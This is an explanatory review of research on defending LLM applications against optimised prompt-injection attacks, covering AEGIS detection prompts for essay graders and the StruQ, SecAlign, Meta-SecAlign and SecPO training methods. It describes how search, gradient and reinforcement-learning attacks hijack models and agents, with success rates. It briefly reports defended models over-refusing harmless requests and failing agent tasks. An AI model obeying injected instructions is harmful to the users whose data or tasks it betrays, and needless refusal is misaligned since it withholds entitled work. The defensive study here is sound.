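# Does adversarial training against optimised prompt attacks scale as a defence for LLM applications?

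## Prompt injection, optimised attacks and adversarial training

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, from the text so far. An LLM application is software that combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the job needs into one prompt, passes it to the model, and acts on the output. Prompt injection is text that someone places in this input to make the model follow their instructions instead of the application's. One proposed defence is adversarial training, in which the defender automatically generates strong attacks and improves the application against them. Researchers disagree about whether this scales, partly because the word "scales" covers at least four different claims.

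An essay grader is a simple example of the problem. A university gives an LLM a rubric and a student's essay and asks for a mark, and a student who wants full marks adds a few lines addressed to the model. Students do this in practice. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on 143 such essays from a course at National Taiwan University, all with injections that had worked.

An agent that reads email is a harder case. An agent is an LLM run in a loop so that it can call tools (search, open a file, send a message), see the result and choose the next step. Anyone can get text to an email agent by emailing its owner. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the model could then forward private mail to the attacker or send the malicious email on to every contact, like a worm. Coding agents have the same weakness. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites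 an incident in which an attacker took one over through the title of a GitHub issue.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix doesn't carry over to LLMs. Inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separate machinery for instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to fully prevent prompt injection.

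Developers still try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the prompt in tags that name its source (system, user, tool). They also train models on an "instruction hierarchy". *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes this hierarchy as ranking the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

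*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so nearly all of the signal came from the style of the text.

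That result comes from one transcript on one small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. The measure of role confusion also predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user of the system. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the injection arrives in outside data, such as a web page or an email. NIST adds that the user is often the one harmed. The email agent is a clear case of indirect injection. The essay grader can face either kind. The injection is direct if students paste their own essays into the tool, and indirect if a teacher runs it over a pile of submissions. David C classes a similar case, an LLM that scores job applicants'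 CVs, as indirect.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. In jailbreaking, the user tries to persuade the model to produce output that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. People often confuse the two terms, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a post.

This confusion matters for defence because a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but refusal is not enough against indirect injection, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*. For every attacked run, they record whether the attacker's task was completed and whether the user's was. An email agent that stops at a suspicious message completes neither. The attack has failed, but the user still has no summary of the inbox, and anyone who can send an email can stop the agent from working. A good defence has to ignore the injected instruction while still using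 the legitimate text around it. Refusal is less of a problem for the grader, since a human can always mark a suspicious essay.

### Optimised attacks

Many people write injections by hand, but in an optimised attack a program finds the injection through automatic search, gradients or reinforcement learning. *OET* (Pan, Liu and Xiao, 2025) states the general problem as fixing the output the attacker wants, then looking for the input whose output comes closest to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the common structure of these attacks as a loop that proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the good ones and uses them to make the next round.

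An attacker's options in that loop depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute anything from them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a set of probabilities or just the finished text.

Search attacks need only the text of the target's response. One LLM, the attacker, rewrites candidate injections, and another, the judge, scores how close the target's response came to the attacker's goal. The search maximises this score and can take hundreds of queries for a single case.

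Gradient attacks maximise the probability that the target model produces a chosen output. They need white-box access because they calculate how changes in the input would affect that probability. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable on text, because a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably.

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker LLM itself. Each injection it writes earns a reward if the target carries out the attacker's task, and training adjusts the attacker LLM's weights to raise the average reward. This requires only black-box access to the target, but the training run costs money. The trained LLM can produce thousands of injections across many tasks, which is why defenders like it as a source of training data.

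A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is revised repeatedly as the attacker observes how the defended system responds. An optimised attack can still be static. For example, an injection that took a thousand rounds of search against one model becomes a static attack once somebody stores it and replays it against another. Researchers also use "adaptive" loosely, as He and colleagues note, with some applying it to any attacker who knows what the defence is.

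Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tried both on Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. The static attacks in their benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with more than 95% for their adaptive search.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training comes from image classification. By 2014 researchers knew that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and that training on such images helped somewhat, but finding them was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a faster method. They computed in a single step whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the classifier's error, then changed every pixel accordingly by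 the same small amount.

In one experiment, training a handwritten-digit network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, with the attacks continually recomputed against the latest version of the network, cut its error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely changed the error rate (86.2% and 90.4% in two variants), so the benefit came from searching for inputs that fool the network, not just from varying the data.

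Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that most later work uses. For a training set of *n* examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer to it, *i* numbers the examples, θ is the model's weights, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add to each input any change δ from an allowed set 𝒮. In the inner problem (max), the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the current model's loss the most on a given input. In the outer problem (min), the defender looks for the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over all inputs, as small as possible. Training alternates between the two problems.

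If the defender gets that number close to zero, no allowed attack works. This guarantee covers only the attacks in 𝒮, and it holds only if the inner search has found the worst case. A weak search underestimates the damage, so the defender minimises the wrong quantity.

For images, the inner search gives consistent results. Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs 100,000 times from random points around the same image and reached nearly the same loss each time, which suggests that the search had missed little. Even so, under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified just over 89% of digits and only 46% of small colour photographs.

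The formula carries over to prompt injection with some relabelling. The clean input *x* is the user's request plus honest data, δ is the injected text, and *y* is the answer the model would have given without it. The set 𝒮 fits badly because it has a natural limit for images, where the attacker has to keep the change too small to notice, but injected text can be anything that would go in an email.

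Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images. Pixels vary continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient in small steps, but text is made of separate tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe this as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of length 20. Nasr and colleagues calculate that one well-known gradient attack spends 500 steps of 512 queries each on a string of that length. That is 256,000 queries for one training example, and the model changes after every update.

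Xhonneux and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. Unlike tokens, embeddings vary continuously, and the whole training run took 299 times less computation than an earlier method that searched over real tokens. The approach worked well against jailbreaks, but Chen and colleagues did not find a similar method effective against prompt injection.

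### Training the weights or improving a prompt

In the formula, θ stands for the model's weights, which Chen and colleagues train so that the model continues with the user's task when it encounters an injection. This requires access to the weights, which a company renting a model from someone else usually lacks. It can also make the model less useful for ordinary tasks. NIST notes that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat, and LLMs trained with an early version of the method, which Xhonneux and colleagues re-examined, often refused harmless requests.

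The other option is to leave the model unchanged and improve a detection prompt, which asks an LLM whether an input contains an injection. Liu and colleagues do this for the essay grader, with one program rewriting the attacks and another rewriting the detection prompt in response. This is still a min-max problem, but the defender is now searching through text as well, so both halves are discrete. The method takes little compute, works on models available only through an API, and produces a prompt that a person can read. However, a detector only flags injections, so something else has to finish the user's task.

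Both approaches are meant to make the LLM judge text correctly. A system-level defence is instead a safeguard built around the model, such as a rule that nothing in an incoming email can trigger the "send" function. Such a rule can hold even when an attack has fooled the model.

### Measuring a defence

Suppose a grader with a detection prompt receives 200 essays, 100 with an injection and 100 without. The detector flags 80 of the injected essays and 10 of the clean ones, and flagged essays go unmarked. Of the 20 injected essays it misses, 12 get the inflated mark the student wanted and 8 get the mark they deserve. Without the detector, the grader would mark 95 of the clean essays correctly, including all 10 that the detector flags.

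| Measure | Share it reports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | attacks that the detector flags | 80 of 100, or 0.80 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | clean inputs that the detector lets through | 90 of 100, or 0.90 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Utility under attack | attacked cases in which the user's task still gets done | 8 of 100, or 8% |
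| Benign utility | clean cases in which the system does its job | 85 of 100, or 85% (95% without the detector) |

ASR and TPR don't add up to 100%, because an injection can get past the detector and still fail to change the grader's output. Liu and colleagues use "ASR" for the rate at which injections get past the detector, which would be 20% here, so their ASR figures aren't comparable with those from work on agents. The 8% is less serious than it looks because a teacher can mark the other essays by hand, but an email agent with the same figure would be useless whenever somebody attacked it.

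The results in the table assume one attempt per case, but real attackers can try again, so a single-attempt ASR close to zero is weak evidence that a defence would stop a persistent attacker. Chen and colleagues report ASR@800, which counts a case as lost if any of 800 attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a one in a thousand chance of success, the attacker would win 55% of cases (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰). In practice, attempts aren't independent. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, which raises the figure, but some cases may resist every attempt, which lowers it.

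### Four meanings of "scales"

Liu and colleagues call adversarial training "scalable and effective". On the most demanding reading, this means it protects against unseen attacks, ones the defender never generated. These range from the mild case of new wording to the severe case of a new attack strategy, meaning a different underlying way of redirecting the model. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists an injection because it detects that the text came from a tool and one that resists because the text resembles attacks from its training. Only the former gives much reason to expect resistance to a new strategy.

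"Scale" could also mean that a defence transfers to other LLMs. A defender would like to run the compute-intensive search once and reuse the result, either by giving a finished detection prompt to a different model or by offline adversarial training. Offline adversarial training trains a model on a stored set of attacks that were optimised earlier, often against another model. Attackers also want to reuse their work, and NIST describes how they develop attacks on a substitute model and then use them against the real target.

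"Scales" can also mean that the defence improves with larger models and more compute. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks needed much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images, which is a reason to hope that bigger models are easier to defend. But attackers' compute grows as well. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence truly secure if a GPU cluster can break it in 24 hours.

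Finally, attackers' goals vary more in some other applications than in essay grading. Everyone who attacks an essay grader wants roughly the same thing, a higher mark, and the application has one output to protect. The sender of a malicious email may want money, passwords, a deleted file or a rescheduled meeting, and some of those look exactly like requests the user might make.

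## The case for training a detection prompt against generated attacks

Teachers at National Taiwan University tried to defend an essay grader by hand before anyone there automated the defence. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a course of 1,028 students in which GPT-4 marked six of the assignments. In an end-of-term survey, 47% of students admitted trying to manipulate the grader. The staff rewrote their grading prompts using published advice and the injections from one early assignment, but students were still telling them that the grader was "ridiculously vulnerable" by the last of the six assignments.

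Detecting injections afterwards seemed to work better. The staff gave GPT-4 each submission, the marking criteria and the original evaluation, and it flagged about 44% of students on the early assignment. The same share admitted to an attempt, although matching totals don't prove that GPT-4 flagged the right students. The staff did not change the marks. They had never told students about the check, and students could have practised against it if they had known.

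Liu and colleagues, at the same university, built AEGIS to automate this work. They point out that most defences that leave the LLM unchanged depend on something a person wrote once, such as a detection prompt or Spotlighting's markers. When attackers find a way around it, someone has to write a new one. AEGIS does the rewriting without access to the LLM's weights, and the defender can train on each stronger attack. This is the reasoning behind the phrase "scalable and effective".

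AEGIS never changes any model's weights, so it is adversarial training only in a broad sense. Two earlier papers took this approach to defending against jailbreaks. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) applied the adversarial training framework to a short defensive text placed before the user's message, updating the text and the attack in turn. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) set an attack agent against a defence agent, also without fine-tuning.

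### How the two sides take turns

Training starts from 50 clean essays written by GPT, 40 for training and 10 for validation. The default LLM throughout is GPT-4.1-mini.

The program first improves the attack while the detection prompt stays fixed. It adds each candidate injection to the essays and records whether the detector flagged it and how much the mark changed. It then rewrites the candidates, tests the new versions and keeps a small pool of the best. At the end of the turn, it picks the one that does best on the validation essays. Next, that attack stays fixed while the program improves the detection prompt in the same way. By default, the program runs eight rounds of this.

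The rewriting step comes from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023). The method runs a prompt on a batch of examples and collects the ones it gets wrong. An LLM reads these errors and writes a criticism of the prompt, called a textual gradient. In a second request, the LLM edits the prompt to fix the problem. The method makes many such edits, tests them on samples of the data and keeps the best few for the next round.

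One of the four test tasks was detecting jailbreaks, using 452 labelled examples. The full method reached an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.80 for a version that generated all its candidate prompts in one go. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The examples stayed fixed during training, whereas in AEGIS the attacks change.

Liu and colleagues also changed the rewriting in two ways. The LLM writes separate feedback for each goal, so a detection prompt gets one set of criticisms about missed attacks and another about false alarms. The LLM also sees a buffer of recent feedback so that it suggests something different next time.

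### How AEGIS scores attacks and defences

An attack on a grader has to escape detection and also raise the mark. Raw gains in marks are hard to compare, because an essay that already has 9 out of 10 can gain only one more. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the gain as a share of the gain available:

$$\Delta S_{\text{rel}}=\frac{S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{benign}}}{S_{\max}-S_{\text{benign}}}$$

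Here *S*<sub>benign</sub> is the mark for the clean essay, *S*<sub>attacked</sub> is its mark with the injection added, and *S*<sub>max</sub> is full marks. Raising an essay from 6 to 9 out of 10 gives 3/4. Going from 8 to 9 gives 1/2, but going from 1 to 2 gives only 1/9. If the clean essay already has full marks, the value is set to zero.

The attack score adds this to the rate at which the injection gets past the detector, which Liu and colleagues call ASR:

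$$S_{\text{attack}}=w_{\text{asr}}\,(\text{ASR})^{p_{\text{asr}}}+w_{\text{sc}}\,(\Delta S_{\text{rel}})^{p_{\text{sc}}}$$

The defence score has the same form, with the true positive rate and true negative rate in place of the attacker's two measures:

$$S_{\text{defense}}=w_{\text{tp}}\,(\text{TPR})^{p_{\text{tp}}}+w_{\text{tn}}\,(\text{TNR})^{p_{\text{tn}}}$$

The weights *w* determine how much each measure counts, and the exponents *p* determine where on the scale improvement counts most. With an exponent above 1, going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the score more than going from 0.1 to 0.2. By default, every weight is 0.5 and every exponent is 1, so both scores are plain averages.

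Because the scores are plain averages, a detector that flags every essay scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. An injection that has no effect can also score close to 0.5, since there is little in it to detect. AEGIS's first attacks were like this. Against a hand-written detection prompt, 97% of them escaped, but they achieved only 1% of the possible gain in marks. By round six both figures had reached 100%. Against the same prompt, 74% of the students' own injections escaped and they achieved 98% of the possible gain, so the search ended up with stronger attacks than the students had written.

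### Results on student essays

Liu and colleagues tested the detection prompts on the 143 student essays with injections and on 100 clean essays from the same course. They ran each test three times and averaged the results.

| Detector | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 Guard | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Human-written detection prompt | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| AEGIS, before training | 0.08 | 0.99 |
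| AEGIS, after 1 round | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AEGIS, after 2 rounds | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| AEGIS, after 4 rounds | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| AEGIS, after 8 rounds | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The human-written prompt from Chiang and colleagues is the most important baseline. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it can miss a student's injection written in ordinary English. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, but as Chiang and colleagues point out, a statement that the score is 100 is harmless almost everywhere except in a grader.

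AEGIS misses about 23 of the 143 injected essays, compared with about 51 for the human-written prompt. It wrongly flags 11 clean essays instead of 9, a difference too small to mean much with 100 essays. The program learned from attacks it had generated itself, in essays written by GPT rather than students, and the improvement carried over to injections that people wrote. Liu and colleagues also report gains when they run the procedure on other LLMs, though the size of these gains varies a lot.

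The rise in TPR from 0.08 to 0.84 is less impressive than it sounds because the starting prompt was so poor. Most of the rise came in the first round, which only brought AEGIS level with an existing human-written prompt. The case for further training rests on the next seven rounds, which raised the TPR by another 0.16 and lowered the TNR by 0.02.

The size of AEGIS's lead also depends on which human-written prompt it is compared with. Another draft of the paper reports a TPR of 0.26 and a TNR of 0.98 for a slightly modified version of the same prompt. The generated attacks achieved their 100% success rate against this modified version, which already missed most student injections.

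Even a TNR of 0.89 would produce many false positives in a class where few students cheat. If 100 students out of 1,000 added an injection, AEGIS would flag 84 of them along with 99 honest students, while the human-written prompt would flag 64 of them and 81 honest students. With either prompt, more than half of the flagged students would be honest, so a person would need to read the essays before anyone lost marks.

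### What the detection prompt learns

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the feedback called a "textual gradient" does not behave like a gradient, which would point reliably towards a better prompt. Giving the method deliberately wrong answers to learn from should have ruined the prompts if the feedback behaved like a gradient, but the paper found no significant drop in accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic.

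They attribute this to the feedback mostly teaching general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom anything specific to the examples. One of their best prompts for logic puzzles included the false claim that these puzzles always have a definite answer, which helped because "unknown" was very rarely correct.

Something similar may be happening in AEGIS. Liu and colleagues print the detection prompts from one run. The first has the LLM check for anything unrelated to the task, which is a poor test for injections about grades when the task is grading an essay. By round four, the prompt lists subtle, conditional and positively worded attempts to influence the grade, and instructs the LLM to report an injection whenever it is uncertain.

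That last instruction would catch more attacks and raise more false alarms even if the detector had learned nothing about what injections look like. This effect could explain part of the jump in the first round, when the TNR fell from 0.99 to 0.91. It explains the later rounds less well, because the TPR rose from 0.75 to 0.84 between rounds two and eight while the TNR hardly moved. The detector seems to have become better at telling the two kinds of essay apart.

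Melcer and colleagues also found that gains stopped early, with accuracy on the training questions about the same after 100 steps as after ten. Their training questions stayed the same throughout, whereas AEGIS's defender faced a new attack each round, which might be why it kept improving.

### Training against a fixed attacker

Liu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. In the most important test, they trained the defender against a fixed set of attacks. It overfitted, detecting those attacks almost perfectly but doing worse on ones it hadn't seen, and its overall TPR was lower than with the full system. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also overfitted, beating that defender almost every time but failing to adapt to a stronger one. The defender's results are a reason to run the attacker's half of the procedure more than once rather than reuse a stored set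 of attacks.

The other parts matter too, though it is less clear how much. Using one feedback measure instead of two lowered the TPR by more than 10%. Removing the buffer lowered it by about 5%, or by 15 to 20% according to the other draft. That draft also says that a defender trained only to raise TPR flags too many clean essays, but its chart shows a TNR of around 0.9 for every variant.

More recent work that trains the weights of agent models supports the result about fixed attackers. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on fixed attack templates, which cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%. Against an attacker LLM that revised its injections during the task, the success rate fell only from 41.3% to 31.0%.

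Training the attacker and defender together cut that second figure to 28.1%, and to 25.8% when each also faced older versions of the other. Co-training was better than fixed templates, but not by a large margin, and most of the finished system's improvement came from a later stage of fine-tuning. AEGIS trains its defender only against the best attack from the latest round. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that including older attacks might help it too.

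Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDeL* that fixed attacks make poor training material because defences learn the surface features of the injections they have seen. They rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, keeping the attacker's goals the same but having the agent carry on normally for a few steps before pursuing them. The attacks' success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, a guardrail that screens for injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against another guardrail, TSGuard. Like Liu and colleagues, they conclude that the attacks have to keep changing during training.

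Learning from failures works less well against some jailbreaks than others. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that improves by storing feedback on its own mistakes. A few feedback examples brought its detection rate close to 100% on four well-known attacks, but it did much worse on PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker LLM keeps refining its prompt. AEGIS trains against an attacker of roughly this type, but the test on student essays doesn't include such an attacker, because the students wrote their injections before AEGIS existed.

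## The case for training the model itself on strong attacks

A detection prompt doesn't make the underlying model any harder to hijack, so an injection that the detector misses can still succeed. Training the model's own weights is meant to make the model itself more resistant. SecPO, from October 2026, makes the most detailed case for training on strong attacks. Its first author, Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley, also led the three earlier defences it grew out of (StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign), and much of the paper criticises them.

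### Training on fixed templates

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give LLMs something like the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. The developer passes the instructions and data separately. A small program joins them with reserved tokens that mark where the data begins, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't fake them.

The markers only work once the model has been trained to follow them. Chen and colleagues started with an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset of instructions, data and good answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added an instruction to the data from another example chosen at random. Some of these injections also included a fake answer to make the original task look finished. They always trained the model on the answer to the original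 instruction.

StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less on two models with 7 billion parameters. The search attack TAP still succeeded 9% of the time on one model and 36% on the other, and the gradient attack GCG succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. Chen and colleagues think optimised attacks do better because they fit the injection to the user's task, while the training injections were unrelated to it. Of the TAP injections they generated against StruQ models, 68% were close in meaning to the original instruction.

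Training something other than the model's weights doesn't solve this problem. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied StruQ's training to five extra tokens placed before the input and left the weights unchanged. GCG still succeeded 48.8% of the time on average across four models, down from 95.2%.

### Training on a good answer and a bad one

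In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) blamed StruQ's training objective, which only raises the probability of the good answer. In an image classifier with ten classes, raising the probability of the right class lowers the probability of the wrong ones. An LLM with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V<sup>L</sup>* possible outputs of length *L*, so the answer the attacker wants can stay fairly likely even as the good answer becomes more likely.

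They therefore gave the model two answers for each injected input, one to prefer and one to avoid. The answer to avoid responds to the injected instruction. Nobody has to write it, because the injected instruction came from another example in the dataset, which already includes an answer.

The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers already used to fit models to human preferences. Its loss is:

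$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{inj}})\big]\Big),\qquad m(x)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here *x*<sub>inj</sub> is the input containing the injection, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the answer to avoid. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability a model gives to answer *y* on input *x*, so *m* measures how strongly the model favours the good answer over the bad one. The subscript θ marks the model being trained, and "ref" marks a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how steeply it rises.

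The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to produce the good answer rather than the bad one. The comparison is meant to stop the model from changing so much that it loses its other abilities.

SecAlign also trained only on templates, but it did much better than StruQ. Chen and colleagues ran three optimised attacks against two instruction-tuned models. The best of the three succeeded 27% and 45% of the time on the two models after StruQ's training, and 1% and 8% of the time after SecAlign's. They concluded that the defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

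That was too optimistic. The attacks in these tests all had the same goal of making the model print one particular word. The follow-up, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), found that GCG alone beat SecAlign in 28.8% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 53.8% on Llama-3.3-70B.

They also found that SecAlign cut the share of AgentDojo's agent tasks that the larger model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%, even with no attack present. SecAlign had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's.

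Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead. It also uses the undefended model's own answers as training targets, so that the model doesn't have to imitate the style of another LLM. Untrusted data goes into a separate "input" role, alongside the usual system and user roles. With these changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. (The improvement over the undefended model is specific to this LLM, and Chen and colleagues can't fully explain it.)

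On static attacks, Meta-SecAlign kept the 70B model's attack success rate below 10% on all six of its benchmarks. GCG still succeeded in 47.1% of cases, and the paper states that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

### Replacing the insecure reference

In the SecPO paper, Chen and colleagues argue that the frozen copy is part of the problem. Under idealised conditions, minimising the DPO loss gives the same model as maximising:

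$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_{\text{inj}},y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})\big)\right]$$

The first term, *r*, rewards secure answers. The second penalises differences from the undefended model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This penalty applies on injected inputs, where the undefended model tends to follow the injection, so in DPO the penalty discourages the same resistance to injections that the reward encourages.

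A better reference would be a model that nobody has, which the paper calls an oracle. It would meet two requirements. On a clean input, it would behave like the undefended model, so it would lose no ability. On an injected input, it would behave as if the injection weren't there. Putting these together gives:

$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})=\pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

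The right-hand side is easy to compute. The trainer made each injected input by adding text to a clean one, so the clean version is still on file, and so is the undefended model. Nobody needs to build the oracle to know how it would respond during training. Substituting it for the reference gives the SecPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{undef}}(x_{\text{clean}})\big]\Big)$$

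The only change from DPO is that the frozen copy reads the clean input instead of the injected one.

Suppose, for example, that the undefended model gives the good answer a log-probability 100 units higher than the attacker's answer on the clean input, but 20 units lower when the injection is present. Partway through training, the new model gives the good answer a log-probability 30 units higher than the attacker's on the injected input.

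The new model has improved by 50 units over the hijacked reference, so with β at 0.1, DPO now updates the weights on this example at only 0.7% of full strength. The model is still 70 units short of the clean reference, so SecPO updates the weights at 99.9% of full strength.

For any single example, DPO and SecPO push the weights in the same direction. SecPO pushes harder on examples where the injection had the most effect on the undefended model, so it isn't the same as DPO with a higher learning rate. When Chen and colleagues trained with each loss on the same template attacks, DPO lowered the log-probability of the attacker's answers to about −400 and SecPO to about −700.

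The mathematical argument has a gap, which the paper admits. The proof that the SecPO loss is equivalent to using the oracle assumes that preferences in the training data follow the Bradley–Terry statistical model, in which the better answer is usually but not always preferred. In the actual data, the good answer is always preferred. The argument is a good reason to try the loss, but only the experiments can show whether it works.

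### Searching for strong attacks during training

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness is that it trains on weak, templated attacks. SecPO replaces the templates with attacks found by a new search against the current model for every training batch.

For each example, the program uses PAIR, a search method adapted from jailbreaking, to run eight searches, each starting from a different template. It adds each candidate injection to the beginning or end of the data and has the current model respond. A judge LLM scores the response from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements, which an attacker LLM uses to rewrite the injection.

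After 30 rounds, the program has made 240 attempts on that example. It keeps the injection with the highest score, whether or not it succeeded, and the model trains on it with the SecPO loss. The program then runs the next batch against the updated model. With 19,157 examples, the run makes about 4.6 million attempts.

Chen and colleagues chose a search because they judged reinforcement learning and gradient attacks too slow to run inside a training loop. They also tried a shortcut that combined direct attacks on the embeddings with DPO. Static attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time across six versions of this shortcut, compared with 1.8% when they used plain templates.

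After about 30 of the roughly 75 updates, the attacker rarely found an injection that worked against the SecPO model, although the same search kept finding better ones against a model trained with DPO. The inner search in a min-max problem can fail like this because no effective attack exists or because the search is too weak to find one. Both explanations are probably partly true here, since longer searches with other methods later beat the finished model.

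### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The full procedure ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Chen and colleagues tested it on SEP, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks with a second instruction hidden in the data. They used three adaptive attacks that had played no part in training:

- **Genetic**, the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues used, with up to 800 attempts per case.
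- **TAP**, the attack that StruQ also faced, again with up to 800 attempts.
- **PISmith**, which trains an attacker LLM by reinforcement learning against each defended model, then gives it ten attempts per case.

An attack counted as a success only if three LLMs, judging it three times each, called it a success every time. This rule could have undercounted successes, but it matched the researchers' own judgements on all 1,024 outputs they read.

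The table also includes a version that trained on the optimised attacks but kept the DPO loss.

| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign (templates, DPO) | Optimised attacks, DPO | Optimised attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static ASR | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Genetic, ASR@800 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP, ASR@800 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| PISmith, ASR@10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
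| Mean benign utility, six benchmarks | 46.9% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 47.5% |

The three defended models perform almost equally against static attacks (first row), so those results are a poor basis for choosing between them. Meta-SecAlign does almost as well as SecPO against static attacks, but adaptive attacks beat it in 85% to 95% of cases.

SecPO's own figures show a large improvement, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But an attacker allowed up to 800 attempts still succeeds in about one case in eight, which is high for an application such as an email agent, since anyone can send it hundreds of messages. An essay grader is less exposed because a student usually submits an essay once, although students who can run the same model at home can practise on it.

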